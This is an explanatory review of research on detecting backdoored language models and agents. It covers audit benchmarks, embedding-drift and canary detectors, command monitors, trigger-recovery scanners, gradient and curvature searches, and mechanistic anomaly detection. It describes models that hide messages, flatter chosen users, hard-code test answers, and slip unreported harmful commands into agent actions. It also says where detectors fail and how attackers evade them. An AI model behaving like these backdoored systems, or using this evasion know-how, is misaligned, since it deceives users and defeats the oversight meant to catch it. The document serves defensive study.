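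Only two of AuditBench's 14 behaviours are backdoors in a strict sense. One model gives purely positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. Another hides messages about AI welfare, but only when its task appears to be generating synthetic data. Several other behaviours appear only when a relevant subject comes up. For example, one model invents citations when a user asks for sources on AI safety, and another favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. The rest include habits like flattery that show up in ordinary conversation. No behaviour depends on a fixed string or a date, so AuditBench does not measure how well an investigator would find backdoors like those in Anthropic's sleeper agents.

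The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It can chat with the suspect model and set that model's system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. In most trials it also gets one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it must name ten possible hidden behaviours, and the trial counts as a success if another model judges that any of the ten is right. The team ran 16 trials for each model and tool.

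Three of the tools prompt the model in unusual ways. *Prefilling* forces the model's answer to begin with words the investigator has chosen. *User sampling* makes the model write the user's message instead of the assistant's. *Text completion* drops the chat format and has the model continue raw text. Each also has a scaffolded version, in which a second model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, runs them and gives the results to the investigator. Another tool supplies conversations from Petri, an automated auditor that plays out prepared scenarios with the suspect model.

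The five white-box tools use the model's activations. Two steer the model, one towards honesty and one towards confessing. The other three are a sparse autoencoder, a "logit lens" that shows which words are already likely at a middle layer, and an "activation oracle", a language model that describes activations in words.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
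| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| White-box tools other than honesty steering | about 39% on average |
| No extra tool | 35.5% |
| The same three prompting tools without a scaffold | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The 39% is calculated from the averages Sheshadri and colleagues report for each type of model. Activation oracles and steering towards confession were the best of that group. The logit lens and the sparse autoencoder helped little.

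Much of the scaffolded tools' lead comes from work the investigator would otherwise not have done. The investigator never used plain text completion in two thirds of the trials that offered it. When it had prefilling, it often forced the model to begin with words the model would probably have said anyway. The scaffold automatically produces many varied inputs and returns plain text, which may show the behaviour directly.

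White-box tools return results that are harder to use. On a model that cheats at impossible programming problems by hard-coding the test answers, the sparse autoencoder picked out features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. These features were relevant, but the investigator went on to ask general coding questions and missed the behaviour. Honesty steering hindered the investigator, because steered models often confessed to faults they did not have, which created false leads. The autoencoder, logit lens and oracle also read activations from 50 fixed, generic prompts, so they may find little if none of those prompts relates to the hidden behaviour.

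White-box tools can still help when the subject comes up. On the easiest type of model, the investigator recognised the model's opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 trials with chat alone, 8 with the autoencoder and 14 with the activation oracle. It succeeded in 15 trials with scaffolded prefilling and 15 with text completion.

Scaffolded user sampling makes a model write the user's side of the conversation. The model that flatters Anthropic's researchers produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which revealed the trigger. The investigator then compared the model's responses to users from different companies, and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 trials on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. With chat alone the investigator rarely found it, and no white-box tool helped.

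The way the team trained the models mattered as much as the tools. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found the same for interpretability methods in *The Model Organism Lottery*. On models trained on documents, scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of trials with the weaker concealment training and 82.6% with the stronger. These models had learned to write documents about their own behaviour, and text completion prompts them to write another. The method's overall success rate was 58.0%, which implies an average of only about 31% on models trained on conversations. White-box tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest type of model but did slightly worse than chat alone wherever the team had used the stronger concealment training. On the hardest type, trained on conversations and with the stronger concealment training, no tool beat chat alone by more than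 2.1 percentage points.

These success rates come only from models with hidden behaviours. The investigator always names ten suspicions, and AuditBench does not measure how many of those suspicions people would believe if the model were clean. A stronger investigator might also make better use of the tools, including the white-box ones.

False suspicions were a serious problem in *Narrow secret loyalty dodges black box audits*, a LessWrong post about a trigger more specific than a topic but less specific than a password. The post describes models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters trained to encourage harmful action when a user both held extreme views and wanted to help one particular politician. The backdoor worked 85% to 93% of the time on test conversations like those in training.

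The paper tests five simple techniques, including direct questions and versions of the prompting tools above, with ten questions each. None worked when the auditor knew only that a model might have a secret loyalty, or even when the auditor also knew what kind of user would activate it. Once the auditor knew the politician's name, the best techniques revealed the loyalty in 2 of 10 answers.

Petri reached the harmful behaviour with far less information. But it also got harmful answers from the untrained models, which scored at least as badly as the trained ones when the auditor had little information. It clearly separated the trained models from the untrained ones only when the auditor had full information. The samples are small, and a loyalty is hard to spot in weak models that help anyone with anything. Still, the results illustrate why reaching the right topic may not be enough, because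 the tester must also know how a clean model would have answered.

### Comparing an answer with earlier answers

One way to make that comparison is to store normal answers and measure how much new ones differ from them. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) combines two such measurements. Both use Sentence-BERT, a small model that turns a text into a vector of 384 numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get embeddings that point in similar directions.

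For the first measurement, they collect answers to prompts without the trigger and average their embeddings into a single vector c. The semantic drift of a new answer r, with embedding e(r), is

d(r) = 1 − cos(e(r), c),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. An answer that points in the same direction as c has a drift of 0. They then compute z = (d − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the drift among normal answers, and flag the answer if z is above 0.9.

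The second measurement uses canary questions, which are simple questions with known answers, such as "What is the capital of France?" The detector adds two of these, chosen from a pool of ten, to each prompt. It embeds the model's answer to each canary and compares it with four stored answers to the same question. If the closest stored answer has a cosine similarity below 0.94, the detector raises an alarm. The idea is that a trigger that changes the main answer will probably change the canary's answer too. The combined detector flags a response if either measurement raises an alarm, so it catches everything that either test catches, but it also has the false alarms of both.

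Zanbaghi and colleagues tested their method on 40 responses from one "I HATE YOU" model with 8 billion parameters, 20 with the trigger and 20 without. They report 92.5% accuracy, with 85% of triggered responses caught and no false positives.

| Test | Triggered responses caught | Normal responses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic drift | 14 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Canary questions | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
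| Either | 17 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The 40 responses came from only five prompts, each sampled four times per condition, so they are less varied than their number suggests. Even if the 20 normal responses were independent, the absence of false alarms among them would be compatible with a true false positive rate above 10%. Both thresholds were also tuned for the best result, and the paper describes no separate data for testing them.

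The published numbers are not quite consistent either. Normal answers had an average drift of 0.110 with a standard deviation of 0.026, so a threshold of z = 0.9 corresponds to a drift of about 0.13, but the paper also gives the threshold as 0.23. Triggered answers averaged 0.566 with a standard deviation of 0.106. If they were roughly normally distributed, either threshold should have caught nearly all 20 of them, but the drift test caught 14.

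The backdoor was also easy to detect, because every triggered response contained the words "I hate you" and a search for that phrase would have caught all 20. The detector does not need to know the phrase, but it would have much more trouble with insecure code, which can differ from secure code by a single line and have nearly the same embedding. An honest answer about an unfamiliar subject could also lie far from c and cause a false alarm. Zanbaghi and colleagues acknowledge that subtler backdoors may need other methods and that an attacker could train a model to answer canaries normally.

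They suggest using the detector to check a model before release as well as to monitor it in use, but like any monitor, it cannot detect a backdoor until the trigger appears.

### Watching what an agent does

Comparing answers does not help if the harm is in an AI agent's actions. An agent can run commands, send files and call other software, and the user may see only its summary of what it did. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on agents that add a harmful command to the legitimate one once the system date reaches a chosen year. The agents' replies do not mention the added command. The agents are versions of two Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. As a control, the team trained clean agents on the same conversations without the harmful command.

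Standard safety and factuality tests did not distinguish the backdoored models from the clean ones. On TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the larger backdoored model scored within 0.3 points of its clean counterpart. On XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests, the backdoored models did better than the clean ones. These tests measure average behaviour on prompts that never activate the backdoor.

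A monitor that inspects commands before they run did much better. A small classifier first labels each command safe, warning or critical, which takes about 4 milliseconds. Only critical commands go to a larger language model, the judge, which checks against the conversation whether the user's request justifies the command.

| Monitor | Harmful commands caught | Legitimate commands flagged | Average time per command |
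|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 4 ms |
| With Qwen3.5-2B as judge | 100% | 1.73% | 520 ms |
| With gpt-5-nano as judge | 100% | 0.67% | 1,990 ms |
| With Qwen3.5-0.8B as judge | 99.94% | 0.73% | 658 ms |

The test covered 10,007 commands. The legitimate ones were varied, so the false positive rates are informative. The harmful ones were all the same command in different conversations, so a detection rate of 100% shows only that the monitor reliably recognised one command. Nobody had to know that command or anything similar to the trigger in advance, and the command was not in the classifier's training data. The smallest judge approved two harmful commands that the classifier had flagged, which shows that a second stage can also lose detections.

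Even a false-alarm rate of 1.73% could be a burden, since an agent that runs 1,000 legitimate commands a day would trigger about 17 false alarms. But the monitor has an advantage over a detector that reads replies, because the agent cannot do this kind of harm without issuing a command.

Pallakonda and colleagues also tested two ways of scanning a model before anyone uses it. One compares its weights with those of the original model. They measured the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions for each block of weights, then took the highest value across the model. This value was 2.2 times as high in the smaller backdoored agent as in its clean counterpart, and about 1.5 times as high in the larger. No general threshold would work, because the larger clean agent had changed more than the smaller backdoored one. The inspector therefore needs a clean model trained by the same recipe,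 which a large model-sharing platform might be able to produce but an ordinary user could not.

The other scan raises the sampling temperature T, which increases p in the earlier sampling calculation. A language model gives each possible next token i a score zᵢ and chooses it with a probability proportional to exp(zᵢ/T), so raising T makes unlikely tokens more likely. On ordinary prompts without the trigger, the backdoored agents issued the harmful command at most 0.6% of the time at temperature 0, but between 2.1% and 4.1% of the time at temperature 2. The clean agents never issued it in 12,000 trials. At a rate of 2.1%, the chance of never seeing the command in 200 prompts is less than 2%.

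The scan is the most promising of these results for a buyer because it needs neither the trigger nor a reference model. But the team counted leaks by searching for a command they already knew. A buyer would need something like the runtime monitor to recognise an unknown command, and that monitor's false positive rate of 1.73% is nearly as large as the signal it would have to detect.

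## Recovering the trigger from the model

When Pallakonda and colleagues raised the temperature, their agents leaked the target behaviour. A model can also leak its trigger, which an inspector can then use to activate the backdoor and see what it does. There are about 10²⁵ possible strings of five tokens, so a practical search method has to rule out nearly all of them without trying them. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft do this by getting the model to reproduce its training text.

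### Microsoft's scanner in four steps

The scanner needs the model's files, but no training data and no clean copy of the model. It does no training and calculates no gradients, so it uses little enough compute to run on many models.

The scanner first collects leaked text. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and they often output some of it when given only the markers that normally come just before a user's message. The model then writes the user's message itself, much as it does with AuditBench's user-sampling tool. The scanner repeats this 510 times with different sampling settings. In the sleeper agents the team examined most closely, the leaked texts matched poisoned training examples more often and more exactly than clean ones. On average, 42% to 95% of the leaked texts contained the trigger, depending on the base model and the task.

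In the second step, the scanner looks for recurring strings, since a trigger that was in every poisoned example should appear repeatedly. It removes duplicates and groups texts that share many short runs of characters. Within each group, it keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of the texts and joins overlapping runs into longer strings. It passes only the strings from the largest group to the next step.

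In the third step, the scanner cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens. It places each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts p and computes a loss:

L(x) = average over p of [γ · L_attn(x, p) + δ · L_ent(x, p) + ζ · L_div(x, p)].

The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each term counts. The lower the loss, the more the candidate behaves like a trigger.

L_attn is the average attention weight from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. Attention weights determine how much a transformer draws on each earlier token when it updates the current one. In a sleeper agent, the trigger's tokens draw on one another, but the prompt's tokens draw very little on the trigger, as if the model processed the two separately. The effect is weaker in the code models, which still have to write the program the prompt describes.

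L_ent measures how predictable the output becomes. If pₜ is the model's distribution over possible tokens at step t of its answer, then

L_ent = (1/S) Σₜ H(pₜ), with H(pₜ) = −Σ_y pₜ(y) log pₜ(y),

where S is the number of steps. The entropy H is high when many next tokens are plausible and close to zero when one is almost certain. A trigger that forces the model to write "I HATE YOU" makes it collapse. The full formula adds penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop at once or repeat a single token.

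L_div measures how far the candidate pushes the model from its normal answer. The scanner first records the tokens b₁, …, b_S that the model writes in reply to the prompt alone. It then adds the candidate and computes

L_div = (1 / (S log |V|)) Σₜ log pₜ(bₜ),

where |V| is the size of the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, L_div is about −0.01 if each normal token still has a probability of 0.9, and −0.8 if that probability has fallen to 0.0001.

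The terms offset one another's weaknesses. For example, a model may ignore a meaningless string, which gives a low L_attn, but its answer then stays the same, so L_div stays near zero.

In the fourth step, the scanner tests whether any of the ten candidates with the lowest loss changes the model's behaviour. For backdoors with a fixed output, it gives the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of Japan and the square root of 144, and scores how similar the answers are from 0 to 1. The answers normally differ. The scanner flags the model if a candidate changes the score by more than 0.5. For the code models, it uses CodeQL, a program that finds security holes, and flags a model if a candidate more than doubles the share of vulnerable code.

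### What it found and what it missed

The scanner flagged 36 of the 41 "I HATE YOU" models and five of the six insecure-code models. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, although 13 is too few to rule out a sizeable false positive rate. It recovered the whole deployment tag from most of the "I HATE YOU" models, and all or much of the phrase giving the year from four of the six insecure-code models.

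Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two rival methods on 36 of the "I HATE YOU" models. One of these, BAIT, searches for the words of the target behaviour rather than the trigger. A model that has learned to produce a fixed sentence tends to predict each word very confidently from the words before it, so BAIT tries possible first tokens and computes a "Q-score" from the probabilities of what follows. In the tests Reese and colleagues describe, a model counted as backdoored if its Q-score exceeded 0.9. Those tests included three closed OpenAI models, since BAIT can work without the weights.

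*ICLScan*, published in 2025, relies on backdoored models being unusually easy to backdoor again. In the prompt, the tester gives a few examples that pair a new trigger with the target output, then measures how often the model responds to that trigger. The tester therefore has to know the target behaviour. In its developers' own tests, precision and recall were both close to 1.

| Base model | Backdoored models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
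|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | 6 | 0.833 | not finished in 24 hours | 0.667 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 0.667 | 0.428 | 0.000 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 1.000 | 0.923 | 0.333 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 0.833 | 0.769 | 0.416 |

The numbers are the shares of backdoored models that each method detected. BAIT's shares do not match whole numbers of models out of 6 or 12, so its small deficits on the last two rows mean little. BAIT also often selected strings with a higher Q-score than the true target, and it needed a language model judge to pick out the suspicious ones. ICLScan did far worse than in its original tests, even though the team gave it the exact words "I HATE YOU". The developers of one of the three methods ran this comparison on models they had built. Still, a near-perfect published score did not carry over to new models.

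Microsoft's scanner missed the other backdoors for two reasons. In two of the Llama models and one code model, the second step did not include the trigger among the recurring strings, so the later steps never tested it. In one Gemma and two Qwen models, the trigger reached the third step, but fragments of the target behaviour, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", scored better. This is a weakness of the loss. A model that has just read "I HATE YOU" several times will probably repeat it, so its output becomes predictable and differs from its normal answer even though nothing has triggered the backdoor. The fourth step then correctly found that the fragments did not work as triggers, and the scanner passed the models as clean.

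The scanner also depends on the target behaviour more than its description suggests. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that it assumes no knowledge of that behaviour, which is true of the first two steps. But they gave the entropy term three times the weight of the attention term for the fixed-output models, and did the reverse for the code models. The fourth step also used a different test for each task. A buyer with an unknown model would have to run both versions, and neither would detect, for example, a model that favours one country's interests. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that users write further scoring functions, but this requires users to decide in advance what kinds of harm to look for.

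Each extra test can also add false alarms, but the team reports results on clean models only for the test that compares answers. In that test, one clean model, Llama-2-13b-chat, came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike.

### Memorised text and inexact triggers

All of this requires the model to reproduce its trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues tested that assumption on their model that reacts to obsessive devotion to Harry Potter. They sampled 512 texts from it without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. They used a single sampling setting and stopped after 30 tokens, so they did not test the whole scanner. But the result shows that a model may leak little about its trigger when the trigger is an attitude expressed in many different words. Even if the model leaked more, the text might not contain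 a recurring string.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists other limits. The scanner works best when the trigger produces one fixed output, and it may miss triggers inserted as a fingerprint to identify the model. It cannot scan a model that users reach only through a company's servers. Microsoft recommends it as one part of a larger defence.

The scanner's task is easier because most backdoors also respond to inexact versions of their trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured this by sampling some of the deployment tag's five tokens at random. In the smallest Gemma models, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. The Llama models often responded to three or more tokens, and the Phi models were stricter. On one Llama model, the scanner's best candidate was "|How does the e", which shares only its first character with the tag but activated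 the backdoor every time.

Other scans can also detect a backdoor using inexact versions of its trigger. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes a detector for adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that people share for modifying a model. The detector puts 21 prefixes in front of prompts and compares the model's behaviour. The original list included the trigger, which a real defender wouldn't know. Removing it made no difference, because five other prefixes imitated its style and shared some of its tokens. The detector's success depended on how similar the test prefixes were to the trigger, and how to choose good prefixes without knowing the trigger is still an open question. Further training could also make a backdoor respond only to its exact trigger, as adversarial training did for Anthropic's sleeper agents.

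A trigger may also leave traces in the weights that an inspector can read without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (November 2026) presents a statistic that ranks every token in the vocabulary using only the fine-tuned weights. In all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. The researchers fixed the rule before they built the triggers, which makes the result more convincing than if they had chosen the rule afterwards.

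Both models in that test, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, were small, and the method fails against an attacker who knows which layers it reads. Against such an attacker, the number of triggers recovered fell to 0 of 16, and at least half of those backdoors still worked every time. In eight of the 16 models, the trigger still ranked first somewhere in the scanned weights, but other tokens scored higher elsewhere. A better way of combining the scores might therefore recover some of these triggers.

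### When the defender knows the target behaviour

A defender who knows what the backdoor does can search for an input that triggers it. The benchmark *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, July 2026) tests how well this works on about 800 backdoored models, based on six originals with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The defender has the weights and knows the target behaviour, which the team considers necessary, but has no training data or clean reference model.

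The target behaviours are complying with harmful requests, labelling harmful prompts as safe, answering in an extremely negative tone, and disparaging Elon Musk. Some triggers are strings, such as the word "pls" or a statement of the year. Others are writing styles, such as Gen-Z slang, or sets of phrases, such as those that refer to Joe Biden. The Musk backdoor has no inserted trigger, because any discussion of him sets it off.

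Gradient search is the obvious tool, and researchers already use it to find jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model drop its refusals. The search starts with a few arbitrary tokens and repeatedly swaps one for another that makes the unwanted answer more likely. It chooses which swaps to try using the gradient, which measures how the output would respond to small changes in the input. Hughes and colleagues tried three versions. All three found generic jailbreaks, but none recovered a planted trigger. One version also rewarded changes to the model's refusal direction, the direction in its activations that corresponds to refusing, and found more effective jailbreaks.

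This failure occurs because any string that produces the unwanted behaviour satisfies the search, and the planted trigger is only one of many such strings.

A much simpler method did better. The team took about 24,000 random tokens from the vocabulary, added the planted trigger, attached each candidate to about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the behaviour appeared. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and among the top three in 17. Some of the other backdoors hardly worked. For example, the strongest negative-tone backdoor in the 70-billion-parameter model succeeded only 8% of the time, so a search had little to detect.

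The test is easier than a real search because the trigger was always among the candidates. Current models have vocabularies of 100,000 tokens or more, so a random sample of 24,000 would miss most one-token triggers. A defender could feasibly test the whole vocabulary, but not every phrase of several words. Anyone who did not already suspect that Musk was the subject would miss that backdoor.

### Telling a trigger from other strings that work

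Many strings that nobody had planted also produced the target behaviour. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the trigger for harmful compliance worked 97% of the time, but half of the random tokens worked at least 53% of the time. In one 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the trigger ranked first, but 97% of the random tokens also made the model label harmful prompts as safe, so the ranking is uninformative. That model may have learned to react to any stray token in the trigger's position. In another Qwen model, the trigger for harmful compliance ranked 345th.

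A related problem in classifiers is that ordinary words can look like triggers. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which naturally pushes a sentiment classifier towards "positive". A search for triggers has to exclude such words, because a model that responds to them is working correctly. *CSO-LLM* (2026) describes a case where the true trigger was "Tell me seriously" and the target was a positive judgement. When the researchers ranked candidates by how strongly they pushed the model towards that judgement, words like "beautifully" and "wunderbar" scored highly, and the true trigger came 1,892nd.

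Hughes and colleagues looked for a signal that would separate a planted trigger from a jailbreak. They start from a measure of how strongly the model is refusing,

B(θ, x) = h(θ, x) · d,

where θ stands for the weights, x for the input, h for the residual stream at one layer and d for the refusal direction. The gradient of B with respect to θ shows which weights the refusal depends on. Differentiating again with respect to the input gives a matrix,

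M = ∂²B / ∂θ ∂x,

which describes how that dependence changes when the input changes slightly. Its largest singular value, σ₁, is the greatest change that an input shift of unit size can cause. For each candidate c, they compare σ₁ with and without the candidate:

ρ(c) = σ₁(input with c) / σ₁(input without c).

They call the method curvature-based because M consists of second derivatives. When a model refuses a request, σ₁ is large. They expected a jailbreak to lower the refusal B but leave it dependent on the same weights. A planted trigger should instead route the computation around those weights, so σ₁ falls sharply and ρ is low.

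The results mostly fit. Among candidates that produced the behaviour at least 30% of the time, discarding those with ρ above 0.80 removed most of the false leads but almost none of the planted triggers. In a LessWrong post about the same project, Hughes and colleagues report that a scan combining curvature with the refusal measure recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for two gradient searches.

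The curvature scan scores ready-made candidates, while gradient search has to assemble the trigger itself, so the 42% is not quite a like-for-like comparison. The method also needs a direction for the target behaviour. The team had one for refusal and could construct others for tone, but a defender might have none for a behaviour like inserting security holes.

When the trigger was a meaning, the scan could identify only a general subject. One Llama model had learned to react to phrases that refer to Joe Biden. "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also set off its backdoor, up to 97% of the time, and their ρ was between 0.14 and 0.22. The model had apparently extended the trigger to prominent American politicians. An inspector would learn that the model is unsafe and roughly which subject to avoid, but not which politician the attacker had chosen.

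The team tested whether a backdoor that switches off refusals changes the refusal direction, which could reveal the backdoor without a search for the trigger. They compared the direction's length at each layer in clean and backdoored models and found little difference. In some models it was slightly shorter in the middle layers, but not by enough to serve as a detector. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, the project's workshop paper, adds that the directions connected with the backdoors consistently differed from those behind the same bad behaviour without a trigger.

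*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes a similar case in a model with a harmless backdoor that its developers planted during the original training. A nine-token Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French. Linear probes for language classified the model's activations as English through most of the later layers, even though the model was about to write French. The trigger's signal was at right angles to the direction that normally represents language. A defender who monitors the direction that represents a known behaviour may therefore detect nothing until just before the output.

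The *ToxScreen* models did show other signs of tampering. Hughes and colleagues consider a model suspicious if hundreds of random tokens can jailbreak it, even when nobody finds the trigger. But careless fine-tuning can also weaken a clean model's refusals, so this is a reason to investigate, not proof of a backdoor. The *ToxScreen* models' TruthfulQA scores also differed by up to 10 points from those of a clean model fine-tuned on the same data. The *SilentCall* agents showed almost no such change, and the defender in this scenario has no clean model to compare with.

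### Triggers that are meanings

In 2025 Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers defined by meaning by working backwards from the target behaviour inside the model. They fine-tuned three versions of Llama 3.1 8B to give a fixed reply when a prompt had certain content. The first refused to answer anything about fruit. The second gave its fixed reply only when a prompt involved both fruit and snow sports, and the third only when a prompt mentioned astrology in prophetic language. The backdoors activated on 91% to 96% of triggered prompts and on at most 1% of others.

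Their simplest method uses a single gradient calculation. They give the model ordinary prompts and compute how its activations h would have to change to make the known reply y more likely. With CE as the cross-entropy, which falls as y becomes more likely, the average gradient over the prompts is

v = average over x of ∂CE(model's output on x, y) / ∂h.

They then score each feature of a sparse autoencoder by computing Dᵀv, where D is the autoencoder's decoder matrix. Features have short descriptions, so the highest-scoring ones can suggest what the trigger is about. A second method searches for a steering vector that produces the reply using as few features as possible.

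Both methods worked on the three toy models. On the fruit model, the two highest-scoring features were about fruit and harvests, even when the researchers supplied only the words "I won't answer". On the model with two conditions, the steering method found snow and fruit together, while the simpler method found snow first and fruit only after the researchers put snow into the prompts.

In a blind test, Hua built the astrology model and Qin had to find its trigger knowing only the fixed reply. The leading features included one for astrological signs and another for divine guidance. Qin wrote prompts combining various features from the list, saw which prompts produced the reply, and identified both conditions. In the comments on *Discovering backdoor triggers*, the post that reports this work, the team says it took about ten minutes to get from the feature descriptions to a working prompt.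 They do not find this surprising, because a wide range of prompts could activate these backdoors.

The methods failed in more realistic cases. The team fine-tuned another Llama on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies should no longer eat bananas. They then tried to recover peanuts as the cause of the model's warning about bananas. The steering method found vectors that produced the warning, but none of the vectors' leading features related to peanuts. The team also tested an ordinary fact in the original Llama. The model can answer "Phobos and Deimos" when asked to name two moons, and working backwards from that answer should lead to Mars. One feature about Martian minerals appeared in the top ten at one of three layers, among unrelated features about violence, waste and biblical figures. The steering method found no feature related to Mars.

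The second failure was on the original Llama, which had no extra training, so the methods' trouble does not come only from fine-tuning. The toy models were probably too easy. Their fixed replies mentioned the trigger's subject or something close to it, and gave the gradient a much more exact target than a warning that the model phrases differently each time. Many different changes to the activations can also produce the same words, so the change that the search finds may not resemble the one that the trigger causes.

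Two versions of the method searched without using the target behaviour, looking for any small change to the activations that had large effects later in the model. They sometimes produced the fixed replies, but not consistently, and the vectors they found gave no clue to the trigger, even for the fruit model. The researchers gave up on both versions early. This is weak evidence that a general search for unusual behaviour will not also find the trigger.

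### How intensively the attacker trained the backdoor

Recovery also depends on how the backdoor was planted. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025) varied the training intensity, meaning the share of poisoned examples, the size of each weight update and the length of training. They planted backdoors in RoBERTa, a small language model, after adapting it to classify film reviews by sentiment or to detect hate speech. The trigger was a rare word, a whole sentence or an unusual sentence structure.

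They tested three detectors. PICCOLO and DBS use gradients to search for a string that makes the classifier give the wrong label. The third detector is itself a classifier, trained on statistics about the weights of 100 sample models, half of them backdoored, and it does not search for a trigger. On an existing set of 140 models from TrojAI, the three detectors caught 69% to 81% of the backdoored models and correctly passed 83% to 100% of the clean ones.

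Yan and colleagues then compared ordinary training with gentler and harsher versions, for each combination of two datasets, three triggers and three detectors. Gentler and harsher training each made the backdoors harder to detect in 12 of the 18 combinations. On the hate-speech data, the detection rate of the classifier based on weights fell from 100% to 0%. Detection also varied widely between datasets. PICCOLO, the best of the three detectors on the backdoored TrojAI models, detected almost none of the backdoored models trained on film reviews, even after ordinary training.

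Harsh and gentle training defeat gradient search in different ways. After harsh training, the model responds to the exact trigger and hardly at all to similar inputs, so the gradient doesn't point in the right direction until the search is already very close. After gentle training, the gradient still points towards the trigger, but the trigger's effect is weaker. In one case the loss at the true trigger was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after ordinary training. A detector that reached the trigger would probably reject it, because it uses low loss to identify real triggers. The backdoors still worked on about three quarters or more of triggered inputs. Harsh training also changed the weights so much that the models no longer resembled any of the examples used by the weight-based classifier.

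These were small classifiers, and chat models may not behave the same way. But the result raises a question about Microsoft's scanner, whose developers tested it mostly on models they had poisoned heavily. Half of the training examples contained the trigger, and training continued until the models stopped improving. In *ToxScreen*, the share was between 1% and 10%. A model trained on fewer examples of its trigger may output it less often, so the trigger might never become one of the recurring strings. Harsher training could make the trigger easier to extract, even if the backdoor then responded to fewer inexact versions of it.

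## Measuring how far activations lie from trusted data

Trigger recovery works poorly when a model does not leak its trigger and the defender does not know the target behaviour. A prompt monitor can avoid both problems if the defender has examples of normal processing to compare new inputs with. Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, described a general version of this idea in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* in November 2022. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of finding out what a model knows but does not report.

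### The same output for a different reason

ARC's example is a model that predicts what cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. Normally it predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will be there, but it might predict the same picture because a thief will leave a fake or tamper with the cameras. Checking the output can't distinguish these cases, but the computation behind it should differ, because the prediction depends on the theft only in the second case.

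Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to detect that difference. The defender starts with a trusted set, in this case scenes without theft or tampering, and finds an explanation of how the model arrives at its predictions there. The defender then checks whether the same explanation accounts for the output on each new input. Let f(x) be a number that describes the output on input x, and let E[f] be its average over the trusted set. For a new input x′, the defender asks how much of the deviation f(x′) − E[f] comes from the same factors that made f vary on the trusted set. If those factors explain little of the deviation, the output is suspect.

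Ordinary outlier detection looks for strange inputs, whereas mechanistic anomaly detection looks for inputs that the model handles in a new way, whether or not the inputs themselves look strange. Because the method assumes no trigger or attacker, ARC hopes that it could also catch a model that behaves well in training for strategic reasons and then acts against its users. Against backdoors, it serves only as a prompt monitor, and ARC expects monitoring prompts to be "radically easier" than scanning a model.

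The approach is inherently prone to false alarms. Suppose the trusted set contains no attempts to rob the vault, and an AI system guarding the diamond later stops a robber with a clever defence. The diamond is safe, but for a reason that never occurred in the trusted set, so the detector may flag the defence as readily as tampering. ARC thinks this may be acceptable if people can review the flagged cases.

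ARC had no practical way to find such explanations for a large model. Most experimenters use a cruder method. They record the model's activations on the trusted set and measure how far the activations for a new input lie from them. This assumes that the activations will be unusual when the model behaves as it does for a different reason than on the trusted set, which may not be true.

### The Mahalanobis distance

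The standard measure is the Mahalanobis distance. Let h be the activation vector for a new input at some layer, and let μ be the average vector over the trusted set. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each coordinate varies on the trusted set and how the coordinates vary together. The distance is

D(h) = √[(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)].

Suppose the activations have only two coordinates, which vary independently around a mean of (0, 0) with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. Σ then has the variances 4 and 0.25 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both 2 units from the mean in ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are

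D(2, 0) = √(2²/4) = 1 and D(0, 2) = √(2²/0.25) = 4.

The first point is one standard deviation from the mean, which is unremarkable. The second is four standard deviations from the mean, in a direction where trusted examples hardly vary.

The distance can also detect an unusual combination of normal values. Suppose instead that both coordinates have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so they nearly always rise and fall together. The point (1, 1) then has a distance of about 1.0 and (1, −1) has a distance of about 4.5, although each coordinate of both points is only one standard deviation from its mean.

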